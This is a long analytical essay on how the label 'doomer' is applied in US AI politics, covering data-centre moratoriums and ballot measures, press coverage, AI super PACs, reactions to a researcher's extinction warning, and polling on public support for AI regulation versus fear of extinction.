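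On jobs, Huang recalled that Geoffrey Hinton had once warned people not to become radiologists because AI would read the scans. Huang said AI had since spread through radiology and the number of radiologists had gone up. He argued that reading scans is a task, while the purpose of the job is to diagnose disease, and that hospitals that can read more scans treat more patients, earn more and hire more doctors. This argument holds only where there is a lot of unmet demand, as in medicine. Huang conceded that if someone's whole purpose is to write the code they are told to write, "maybe you're gonna get replaced by the AI".

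On the *All-In* podcast in December 2025, Sacks cited a Vanguard study of occupations highly exposed to AI, in which jobs had grown by 1.7% and wages by 3.8%, compared with 0.8% and 0.7% in other occupations. He also cited research from Yale's Budget Lab that found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. These findings are decent evidence that AI had not yet destroyed a great many jobs, but much weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast, which was about entry-level workers over the next few years. An occupation can grow while firms stop hiring graduates into it. Lichtenberg pointed to a survey that showed layoffs up 140% in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates", but layoff figures vary a lot from month to month.

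People can argue about job losses and data centres without mentioning extinction. State legislators deciding whether employers should report layoffs caused by AI need to know how many such layoffs are likely, and whether employers can identify the cause honestly. They could put the risk of human extinction at zero or at 50% and still disagree about the bill for ordinary reasons.

### Data centres on the ballot

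Senator Bernie Sanders was the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on new data centres, in late 2025, and most Democrats asked about it at the time rejected the idea, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new projects that need at least 20 megawatts until Congress sets safeguards for AI (Webull summarizes the terms). A 20-megawatt centre running at full power all year would use about as much electricity as 16,000 American homes.

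The idea of pausing data centre construction spread quickly. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year halt to new large data centres, the first statewide ban. Impakter lists four Michigan communities, including Warren and Sterling Heights, that forced pauses in construction.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bloomberg reported that only one town sided with the industry. Gault's *American Voters Overwhelmingly Reject AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the number of states at 13. Six cities banned data centres outright, and 12 places limited how many megawatts data centres could draw.

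The opponents' reasons were mostly local. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) lists higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise from cooling systems and environmental damage. It also cites a Gallup survey from May in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. In Texas, opponents also objected to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed "the same people who are closing our schools" giving billions to data centres.

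### Luddites, decels and Chinese propaganda

The most common insult was "Luddite", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early 19th century because they feared for their livelihoods. In *Luddites are winning the data center debate*, a Washington Examiner column, Harsanyi (2026) called the most effective opponents "the same Luddites who've spread environmental apocalypticism". He was accusing them of false prophecy, much as someone who says "doomer" does, but about the environment. The Patriot Post's *The Data Center Conundrum* reports that the Washington Post's editorial board wrote that a national ban "would make the Luddites look good".

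"Luddite" isn't always hostile. *Why Is the AI-Era "Luddite Movement" Happening in America?* (Zhou, 2026) uses it as a historical comparison, and an Impakter writer asks "Are we being Luddites?" The word suits a worker who expects a machine to take her job, but it is a poor fit for a homeowner kept awake by a data centre's cooling fans, who may not object to AI if it runs further away.

An *All-In* host introduced Senator Bernie Sanders's moratorium as "a major decel pitch". The insult was fairly accurate in this case, because Sanders said he wanted to "slow down the revolution and protect workers", according to his office's *‘Slow this thing down’*. Sanders recalls that critics called him and Ocasio-Cortez "radical", "crazy" and "extremists".

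Some blamed China for opposition to data centres. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on public opinion, and that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said places trying to build data centres were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda. The investor Kevin O'Leary made similar accusations about opponents of his project in Utah. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) found little evidence of a coordinated campaign. It checked the tax documents of one accused group, Alliance for a Better Utah, and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, which was normal for the group. Those documents can't rule out money that arrived later.

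### Where "doomer" came closest

In December 2025, on the *All-In* episode about Sanders's plan, Sacks described the Future of Life Institute as a "doomer group" that expects AI to become sentient and replace humans (transcript in All-In's *Bernie Sanders*, 2025). He said it funds "a lot of these NIMBY organizations that are opposing data centers". (NIMBY stands for "not in my back yard".) He used "doomer" in the narrow sense, for the funder, and called the local opponents NIMBYs. He cited a Semafor article for a related claim, that the institute paid for journalism fellowships, but he didn't name any of the local groups.

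Sacks applied his theory of doomer money to zoning. Unlike his remarks in August, this argument targeted a specific proposal. He called talk of states' rights and affordability "a red herring" and said that a growing number of people simply wanted all the progress to stop.

A later episode of *All-In* may go further. It was published in August 2026, after the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had restricted data centres by executive order, and its title included "Datacenter Panic" and "AI Doomer Trap". According to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), the hosts Chamath Palihapitiya and Jason Calacanis attributed the orders to voters' opposition, and said this opposition came from AI "doomerism" rather than technical concerns. Summify's summary of the episode (2026) also describes doomerism as fuelling the panic.

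If the hosts said this, it is the closest example here of calling data-centre opponents doomers, and it was about actual rules. But both summaries appear to be machine-written, and the word may have come from the episode's title. Shortform also reports that the same two hosts said voters object to data centres as symbols of elite wealth. Either the hosts thought the opposition had two causes, or "doomerism" had come to mean resenting billionaires. Shortform's own glossary defines the term as a belief in catastrophes "such as massive job loss or loss of human control", which covers unemployment as well as extinction.

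### Questions for a utility commission

The cost of supplying power to a data centre doesn't depend on whether AI ever threatens anyone's life. If an electricity company spends $200 million on power lines and generators for a new data centre and spreads the cost over 400,000 households, each pays $500 before interest. If the data centre pays instead, households owe nothing unless it closes after, say, five years with most of the debt outstanding. Regulators can guard against that by demanding a deposit or a long contract. Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026) calls for roughly this when it says states should make technology companies bear the social costs of speculative data centres.

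Water is also a local question. Sacks called the complaints about it "a total hoax", and the claim that data centres use less water than golf courses came up on the podcast. Even if that is true nationally, a dry county's wells may not be able to supply a data centre.

A critic of the moratoriums wrote in UnHerd that every objection on Sanders's list, apart from superhuman computers running amok, could apply to a factory. He thinks many progressive opponents really object to industrial development as such, because the debate would be "boring and technical" if water, electricity and pollution were the only issues. That makes them sound like opponents of industry rather than doomers. Brookings accepts that the public's concern about rates, water and the environment is genuine, but prefers oversight to a moratorium.

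The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* proposes a temporary halt to construction, so that states, towns and utility commissions can write their rules before more data centres are built. The institute belongs to the AI ethics camp, and its argument doesn't depend on fear of extinction. On the other side, politicians of both parties have argued that data centres bring tax revenue and construction jobs, and that a town that waits may lose them to its neighbour.

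Sanders's bill is less purely about utilities than the local measures are. His objections include runaway superhuman machines, and the pause would last until Congress had dealt with AI itself, even if electricity became cheaper. Someone who called him a doomer over the bill might be using the word in its narrow sense. It would be much harder to say that of someone who used the word against a town for limiting a building's power use.

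## How news coverage assigns the word

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, David Sacks again criticized Bernie Sanders's proposed pause on data centres. The phrase "AI doomer mindset" in Fortune's report on the event is the reporter's, and Sacks's quoted remarks are about pessimism and state laws. A reader skimming the article could think he had called the supporters of those laws doomers.

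Journalists have to give each side in a dispute a short name. If they call whichever side wants more rules "doomers", the word's meaning can broaden even if no politician uses it that way.

### Sacks at Davos

Near the top of *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026), Bove wrote that, according to Sacks, the "so-called AI doomer mindset" amounted to a "self-inflicted injury". Only "self-inflicted injury" is a quotation from Sacks. Bove defined the mindset as the view that unconstrained AI will be a net negative for humanity, "potentially even causing societal collapse".

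In the quotations that follow, Sacks said optimism about AI was "a lot lower" in Western countries, feared a "fit of pessimism", and worried that 1,200 state laws could make America lose the AI race. Bove attributed the pessimism to an "overregulatory approach" and gave Sanders's moratorium as an example.

The word spreads in four steps:

1. Sacks complains about pessimism and about too many state laws.
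2. Bove calls the pessimism a "doomer mindset" and defines it partly by the collapse of society.
3. The examples of what Sacks objects to are state laws and a pause on data centres.
4. The reader concludes that people who want those things have the doomer mindset.

Bove had some excuse for using the word "doomer". Sacks had been using it for months, so Bove could fairly guess that he would accept it as a summary, and Sacks may have said it on stage in a remark that Bove didn't quote. But Bove's definition is loose even apart from the state laws, because someone who expects AI to destroy more jobs than it creates might well call it a net negative for humanity without expecting anyone to die.

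Later in the article, Bove pointed out that pessimism about AI wasn't confined to one party. His examples were Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who wanted more limits on building data centres, and a House committee that broadly agreed on the possible risks of exposing children to AI. He didn't call DeSantis or the committee doomers, but he had introduced pessimism as a fear of social collapse and was now using the term to include concerns about AI in classrooms.

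The headline writer was more careful and quoted "pessimism", which Sacks did say. The headline on Roytburg's Fortune article two months earlier also quoted a phrase Sacks had written, "Doomer Industrial Complex".

### "Boomers" and "doomers"

Reporters had a similar problem when political groups formed to fight over AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, the AI investors' political group, started in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give it to candidates or coordinate with them.

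Leading the Future's launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), does not use the word "doomer" or mention extinction. The group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China overtake America in AI or make AI's benefits harder to deliver, and to oppose anyone who supported "that agenda". Those policies could include a hiring audit requirement as easily as a rule about runaway AI.

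The news reports described the group's opponents differently. The table compares the launch statement with SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025), the Washington Post's *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025), and Fortune's *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

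| Source | What the group would counter | The danger mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Launch statement, in Georgia CEO | "misinformation and anti-innovation narratives" | None |
| SiliconANGLE | Calls from "doomer" voices in the tech community | AI systems that become too powerful |
| Washington Post | A faction "known in tech circles as 'AI doomers'" | Chatbots that evolve until they threaten human survival |
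| Quiroz-Gutierrez | A pro-regulation narrative spread by well-known researchers | The risks of more powerful AI |

SiliconANGLE called countering the doomers one of the group's "stated goals". The launch statement does not include this goal, though the group's leaders also spoke to the Wall Street Journal and may have said something like it there. Another trade article, *Silicon Valley Seeds Pro-AI Super PACs With More Than $100 Million*, similarly described the new super PACs as countering "a swelling national narrative of 'AI doomers'".

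These reporters mostly used "doomer" in something close to the narrow sense, but they changed the apparent purpose of the campaign. Leading the Future had announced a fight against regulation it considered excessive, and reporters described a fight against people who fear that AI will overpower humanity. If the group then spent money against a candidate over a deepfake law, a reader who remembered the coverage might assume the candidate was a doomer.

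The Washington Post article also has a passage that may show the campaign itself using the word. An anonymous person familiar with the group's development said it would concentrate on states whose new laws appeared to "align with doomers" or to hold AI back, and would also target counties that restricted the building of AI infrastructure. The words are the reporter's paraphrase, so they are not good evidence that an insider used the term broadly. The "or" also suggests that a law could slow AI down without being a doomer law.

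The group planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, but that choice doesn't settle what the insider meant. Legislators in the first three states had introduced bills on the most powerful models, which would fit the narrow sense. But California legislators had also introduced more than 50 AI-related bills that year, on many subjects.

According to the Washington Post, Marc Andreessen called the doomers' efforts to get more regulation "doomer astroturf", meaning a fake grassroots movement. The article applies his phrase to people who warn about threats to human survival, so this too looks like narrow use of the word, though he was also making an accusation about who was paying for the movement.

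The Washington Post paired "doomers" with "AI boomers", who want the industry to accelerate without restrictions. This pairing leaves no name for anyone else. A civil-rights lawyer who thinks talk of superintelligence is silly but wants hiring software tested is neither a boomer nor a doomer in the Post's sense. A reporter who has only these two labels will probably call her a doomer because she wants a rule.

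ZeroHedge, a financial website, came close to doing this in December 2025. Its article survives in a repost, Awesome Capital's *AI Campaign War Is Coming* (2025), and describes a contest between pro-industry "AI boomers" and "regulation-minded 'AI doomers'". The doomers in question were two former members of Congress, Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat. They were starting super PACs to support candidates who wanted stronger AI regulation. The article lists four "doomer priorities":

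- enforceable rules on deployment, safety testing, transparency and accountability for harm;
- power for the states to regulate AI if Congress doesn't;
- limits on selling advanced AI chips to China;
- public trust, on the theory that politicians will overreact if voters lose confidence in AI.

None of these mentions extinction or loss of control over AI, and only safety testing is even loosely related to those fears. Under the second item, the word would also cover the 99 senators who had voted five months earlier to let states keep regulating AI. The label fits the chip limits even less, because Carson defended them on national security grounds. That is an argument for keeping America's lead over China, which Leading the Future says it wants too.

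The list of what "boomers" want further widens the "doomer" category. According to the list, boomers think "safety, bias, and misuse concerns" can be managed after a product is released. With only two camps, anyone who wants software tested for bias before release is counted as a doomer. But wanting regulation doesn't really separate the camps, because Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future also told the reporters he wanted a national "regulatory framework", though a friendlier one.

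Nobody quoted in the article says "doomer". Carson said that most people were "anxious" about AI, not opposed to it, and he and Stewart rejected the label "anti-AI". The article credits the spending figures to Punchbowl News, a Washington outlet, so the two labels may have started there or with ZeroHedge. Either way, this is the clearest case of a reporter using "doomer" in the wide sense for named people because they want AI rules, though the evidence would be stronger if Carson and Stewart had denied any fear of extinction.

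Later events gave the label slightly more support. Carson and Stewart's effort became Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs. Its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic's leaders warn of catastrophe, so an opponent could say that doomer money, in the narrow sense, funded the group. But ZeroHedge had applied the label before that donation and for other reasons.

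Other outlets explained what the groups wanted without using "doomer", which gave readers more information. Axios described Public First Action as a nonprofit that "advocates for AI safety and transparency". Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* called the Carson and Stewart committees "pro-regulation". When another group, championed by Sacks, announced plans to spend more than $100 million, Fox News wrote that the group would oppose candidates "pushing for stricter AI rules" (Macias (2026), *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*).

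The choice of words affects candidates as well as lobbyists. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $23.5 million on dozens of races, from Texas to Montana. The group's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had supported state AI regulation and was running for Congress. According to a CNBC report republished by Rep. Lieu's office in July 2026, Public First Action had by then backed candidates in 11 races, all of whom had won except Bores, and planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by November. If every article on those races had said "boomers against doomers", the coverage would have attributed views about the end of the world to dozens of local candidates.

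### Two "doomer moments"

Journalists who sympathize with AI safety also use the word loosely. In spring 2026, Platformer published a column about the Trump administration's "AI doomer moment", when officials who had "all but sneered" at AI safety became worried about a new model. Vice President Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" a year earlier, but the White House was now discussing an executive order that might require the government to review powerful models before release.

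The cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model very good at finding ways to break into computer systems. Anthropic had given it to about 50 companies and wanted to extend access to about 120, but the White House objected on security grounds. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models through an office called the US AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it in 2025. At the renaming, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security.

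The officials were mainly worried about hackers. A cyberattack on power stations could be a catastrophe, so the narrow sense of "doomer" isn't absurd here, but an agency that looks for security holes in Microsoft's products isn't predicting human extinction. Platformer was also joking at Sacks's expense, and its column ends by observing that his "doomer industrial complex" now included federal agencies and Trump officials. The columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thought they should have taken the danger seriously all along.

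Officials changed their tone only about what the most powerful models could do, and they didn't become friendlier to state rules. Platformer noted that they had just been pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency.

Fortune used the same phrase in September 2026 for something quite different. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, referred to the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had written that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Here "doomer" clearly has its narrow sense again.

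Much of the other coverage also used the word narrowly. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* made a joke of the word and reported that the journalist Taylor Lorenz had accused Coxon of "doomer posting". Coxon told Time that the word was "kind of insane", because the heads of AI companies say similar things in public. He was objecting to the implication that his view was eccentric, but someone who thinks AI may kill everybody within four years fits the narrow definition even if chief executives agree.

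News coverage didn't apply the label to critics with more ordinary worries. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* included the AI researcher Gary Marcus among those who didn't accept the warning. Marcus considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans. In The Intercept's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) complained that the choice between apocalypse and redemption made people ignore data centres and AI weapons. Both would be doomers in the wide sense of the word, but Lennard used the language of doom for tech executives.

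Lichtenberg connected Coxon's warning with data centres but treated them as separate concerns. He wanted to explain why the post spread so much further than a similar resignation message by Jan Leike of OpenAI, which got 6.1 million views in 2024. One reason he gave was that the public had since come to view the industry less favourably. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said it was not good to build data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People annoyed about their bills may have been more willing to share a frightening post about the companies responsible.

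His other explanation was the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it. He points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of the audience therefore doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

### The administration's reply

At an industry conference, Emil Michael of the Defense Department dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that he expected the free market and cooperation between industry and government to limit the harm. Sacks demanded that Anthropic's share offering wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the fight against state AI laws, nevertheless called the risk "scary as hell".

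President Trump said he had no concerns about AI extinction, according to Constantin (2026), *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. On 14 September he went much further, calling the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and telling a technology conference by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over", as Basu (2026) reported for Axios in *I am the Hoax Buster*. The word "doomers" came from Axios, which described a "war on AI doomers" in the article's headline. Trump used the word "hoax", which he also used for the Russia investigation and climate change.

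Trump was responding to a warning about extinction when he wrote that the only "guardrails" AI needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Taken literally, this rules out hiring audits and chatbot notices as well as limits on superintelligence, but he named no ordinary law, so the post is weak evidence of his views on hiring audits. Still, the article puts his dismissal of guardrails under a headline about doomers, and a reader could reasonably conclude that "doomers" are the people who want guardrails.

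At least one official may have used the word directly. *AI and the end of humanity*, on the website Sugata AI, reproduces a CNN headline in which an unnamed Trump official says "OK, 'doomer'", a play on the put-down "OK, boomer". The text underneath, which appears to be machine-written, concerns Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, so the target fits the narrow sense of the word. But the text reverses the joke's meaning by describing the official as "adopting the mantle of the 'doomer'", and a reader who saw only this version would think the official had sided with the doomers.

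Even so, someone in the administration might have agreed with Coxon. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) relayed a report that officials were split over whether to rein in AI, while the president called the danger a hoax.

Some commentators used Coxon's warning against proposals for regulation. Basu reported that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election and to competition from open-source AI. The conservative site Legal Insurrection asked in a headline whether the threat was real or a publicity stunt, and said doomsday warnings "Coincide With Push for New Regulations" (Stauffer (2026), *Real Threat or PR Stunt*).

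The Daily Wire made the fullest version of this argument. Its commentator called the resignation "an op" to help Anthropic get rules that would eliminate its competitors, including "non-woke" ones. As evidence, he cited a researcher who had found that officers of three AI policy groups reposted Coxon within 15 minutes, and that one investor in Anthropic had funded all three groups or their affiliates. This is weak evidence of coordination, because people who work on the same subject normally pay attention to one another, and the Wall Street Journal had just published the story. Coxon denied coordinating with anyone.

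The commentator also warned that Democrats would use AI regulation to censor their opponents, so his argument wasn't only about extinction. But he wrote that companies shouldn't be free to do whatever they liked with "no controls or regulations of any kind", and that the government should take warnings like Coxon's seriously.

Politicians who wanted regulation had made the connection easier. The Daily Wire cited a count of 22 governors and members of Congress who answered Coxon's post with calls to regulate AI. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, responded by mentioning a state law he had signed on transparency and whistleblower protection. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, brought up who should own the profits from AI. When supporters present ordinary rules and extinction in the same post, it is harder to complain that opponents have lumped the two together.

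### Counting the word

The many numbers in the September coverage measure how many people saw Coxon's post, not how often anyone wrote "doomer" or what they meant by it. A simple search for the word would also mislead, because it would not distinguish Sacks's own phrase from a reporter's paraphrase or a joke about him.

Republication makes the problem worse, because a program that counted pages would count each republished use at least twice. The Washington Post's article on Leading the Future also ran on a New Zealand radio station's website, ZeroHedge's also appeared on a blog, and CNN's headline reappeared above a new and wrong article.

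A better count would start with all news articles about AI regulation, including those that say "pro-regulation" instead of "doomer". After removing duplicates, researchers could classify each use of "doomer" as narrow or wide and note whether it was the reporter's own word. A random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of wide uses to within about five percentage points. Two people would need to classify each article independently, because they would probably disagree about cases such as Platformer's headline.

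## Whether people who want AI rules expect extinction

Calling supporters of AI rules "doomers" implies that they expect AI to destroy humanity. Several of the best-known supporters do not, but they could be exceptions. Only opinion polls can show what most supporters believe.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". The paper compares a language model to a parrot because the model strings likely words together without understanding them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote it, criticized the letter within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling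 for AI pause that cited their research*.

The four supported regulating AI. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says the harms of AI are "real and present" and that regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also complained that the letter promoted a story about AI that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. David Sacks later made a similar complaint about doomer money.

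In an essay two months later, Marc Andreessen counted AI ethicists among the paid doomers. Mitchell fit that description. She was then chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face and had just helped write one of the best-known attacks on extinction talk.

The AI Now Institute argues that worries about extinction drew the most attention in 2023 and "often eclipsed" the harms of corporate control of AI, so policymakers did less to pass new rules or enforce existing laws. It adds that most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and industry-led, which brought governments closer to the companies.

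*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms largely unsupported, because attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside such talk. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on individuals and found that exposure to stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. The same review notes that this doesn't settle whether funding and institutions' agendas are affected. AI Now's complaint is mostly about institutions, so the experiment doesn't refute it, but the complaint still needs its own evidence.

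AI Now's argument is also limited evidence of what people believe about extinction, because a person can consider talk of extinction a distraction for regulators and still put the odds of it at 5%.

### "Doomer" from the other direction

*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute, opens with a Senate forum in late 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone there for their p(doom), and answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna say such estimates are "based in fantasy" and call p(doom) "the wrong metric".

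They would rather talk about Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, two black residents of Detroit whom police arrested for thefts after facial recognition software wrongly matched their pictures to video footage. Woodruff was eight months pregnant. The book also objects to software that screens résumés and approves loans, which Colorado's discrimination law covered, and calls on lawmakers to "enact smart policy".

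Bender and Hanna use "doomer" freely as an insult. According to its title, one chapter of their book explains why neither "AI Doomers" nor "AI Boosters" make sense. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender called doomerism "another kind of AI hype", because a warning that a product might kill everybody also advertises how powerful it is. She said both camps think AI is imminent and inevitable and disagree only about the outcome. The book has a shorter version, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster", which is quoted in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*.

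Andreessen calls people who work on AI ethics doomers, but Bender and Hanna, two of the best-known people in AI ethics, use the word for other people. Andreessen thinks doomers are too hostile to AI, while Bender and Hanna think they are far too impressed by it.

Bernie Sanders has been attacked from both sides. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts criticised his plan to pause data centre construction. Then Sanders hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and the description of Bender and Hanna's podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) mocked his "descent into doomerism". That description used the word in its narrow sense, since the panel was about extinction. AI Now also wants a pause on data centres, so supporting one doesn't reliably show what someone thinks AI will do.

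Bender and Hanna think AI is mostly hype, so they do not expect it to cause human extinction. A newsletter post called *"The AI Con" Con* replies that their book describes AI as it was in 2020. That is a fair criticism, and models have improved a great deal since the book came out, but this section is about what Bender and Hanna believe, whether or not they are right.

### Two sceptics in September 2026

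Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 drew replies from other people who want AI reined in but don't expect it to kill everyone. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the worried researchers are sincere but doesn't believe their warnings. He compares the Rationalists, an online movement to which many of them belong, to Scientologists. He fears instead that companies will make everything worse in a rush towards "an imaginary tech future".

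Karpf still wants the industry slowed down, mainly through fights over data centres. He says he would strongly favour pressing for robust regulation if Kamala Harris were president, but he doesn't trust the Trump administration to write it. The insult "decel" would be reasonably accurate for him, but "doomer" would fit only in its wide sense.

He also thinks most people who expect extinction don't want the government to regulate AI, because they trust themselves more than the government. That is too sweeping, given how much donors worried about catastrophe have spent on groups that write AI bills. But some people who fear AI would surely rather leave it to the AI labs, so expecting extinction doesn't reliably lead people to support rules either.

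The technology journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls mass extinction by software "a completely unsubstantiated claim" and says the press has missed a deadlier problem, which is that America's public interest regulators "no longer function". Yet he accepts that criminals could use AI to develop biological weapons or take down an energy grid, either of which might count as a catastrophe. He rejects the idea of software that becomes aware and kills everyone, but he shares more of the doomers' worries than his headline suggests.

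### Two polls that asked about both

Karpf, Bode, Bender and Hanna show that a person can want AI rules without expecting extinction, but they write about AI for a living and may not be typical. Polls by YouGov (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked ordinary Americans about both rules and extinction.

| | YouGov | Quinnipiac University Poll |
|---|---|---|
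| Date | 31 March to 2 April | Released 30 September |
| Sample | 1,099 adult citizens from an opt-in online panel | US adults |
| Rules | 75% said AI should be much more regulated (48%) or somewhat more (27%) | 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development |
| Extinction | 45% were very (18%) or somewhat (27%) concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival |

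The two extinction figures are 28 points apart, but they come from differently worded questions. It is easier to worry that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. YouGov also had 18% who weren't sure, against about 2% who gave Quinnipiac no answer, so the gap shouldn't be read as a change of mind over the summer. Coxon's warning came out three weeks before the Quinnipiac results and probably had some effect, but the polls can't show how much.

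Neither question measures whether someone is a doomer in the narrow sense. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could truthfully tell either pollster that she was very concerned, just as people buy fire insurance out of concern about a fire they don't expect.

The two rows don't establish that people want rules because they fear extinction, since separate totals don't show how far the two groups overlap. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 want more AI rules and 60 worry about extinction. All 60 supporters of rules could be worried, or as few as a third of them could be, if 20 people hold both views, 40 only want rules and 40 only worry.

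YouGov asked the same people both questions, but its published tables break the answers down by age, party and income, not by each other. Per 100 people, its totals fit any of these arrangements:

| Overlap | Want rules and are concerned | Only want rules | Only concerned | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 20 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| If the answers are unrelated | 34 | 41 | 11 | 14 |
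| Largest possible | 45 | 30 | 0 | 25 |

Between 27% and 60% of the people who wanted more regulation were concerned about the end of the human race, give or take a few points for sampling error. The rest, at least 40%, said they weren't concerned or weren't sure. Only 18% of the whole sample were *very* concerned, so even if all of them wanted more regulation, they would be less than a quarter of its supporters.

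The Quinnipiac figures support the inference much more strongly. Both majorities are so large that at least 69% of the people who supported safety standards must also have been concerned about human survival, and the figure could be as high as 85%. But 73% of all respondents were concerned, so supporters of the standards don't differ much from the general public. At most 44% of supporters were very concerned.

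In a dispute such as preemption, the totals don't show whether the people who want AI rules are concerned about extinction. YouGov found that 40% opposed letting the federal government block state AI laws, 31% supported it and the rest weren't sure. With 45% concerned about extinction, all of the opponents of preemption could have been concerned, or none. YouGov has the individual answers and could presumably check quickly.

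### People who like AI also want rules

The nearest thing to the missing table comes from the University of Pennsylvania. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. It then broke that answer down by what people expected AI to do to the United States over the next ten years:

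- Among those who expected a very negative impact, 83% said "too little".
- Among those who expected equal good and harm, 57% did.
- Among those who expected a very positive impact, 43% did.

The last group had only about 90 people, so its figure could easily be off by ten points or more. Still, many people who are delighted with AI want more of it regulated.

People expecting a very negative impact were 22% of the sample. Those of them who said "too little" were about 18% of the sample, but only 28% of everyone who gave that answer. Most people who expect extinction within ten years would presumably predict a very negative impact, as would many others who were thinking about jobs. Someone who expects extinction in 2060 might answer differently, so 28% isn't a strict upper limit on the share of doomers among supporters of regulation.

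Other research finds support for rules among people who aren't especially frightened. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes a comparison of American voters with AI experts. Both groups favoured regulation, although the voters thought large-scale risks were more likely and would be more damaging. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) separates people who see AI as a risk from people who see it as an opportunity. Among those who see an opportunity, support for regulation depended more on their views of the policies themselves and less on ideology.

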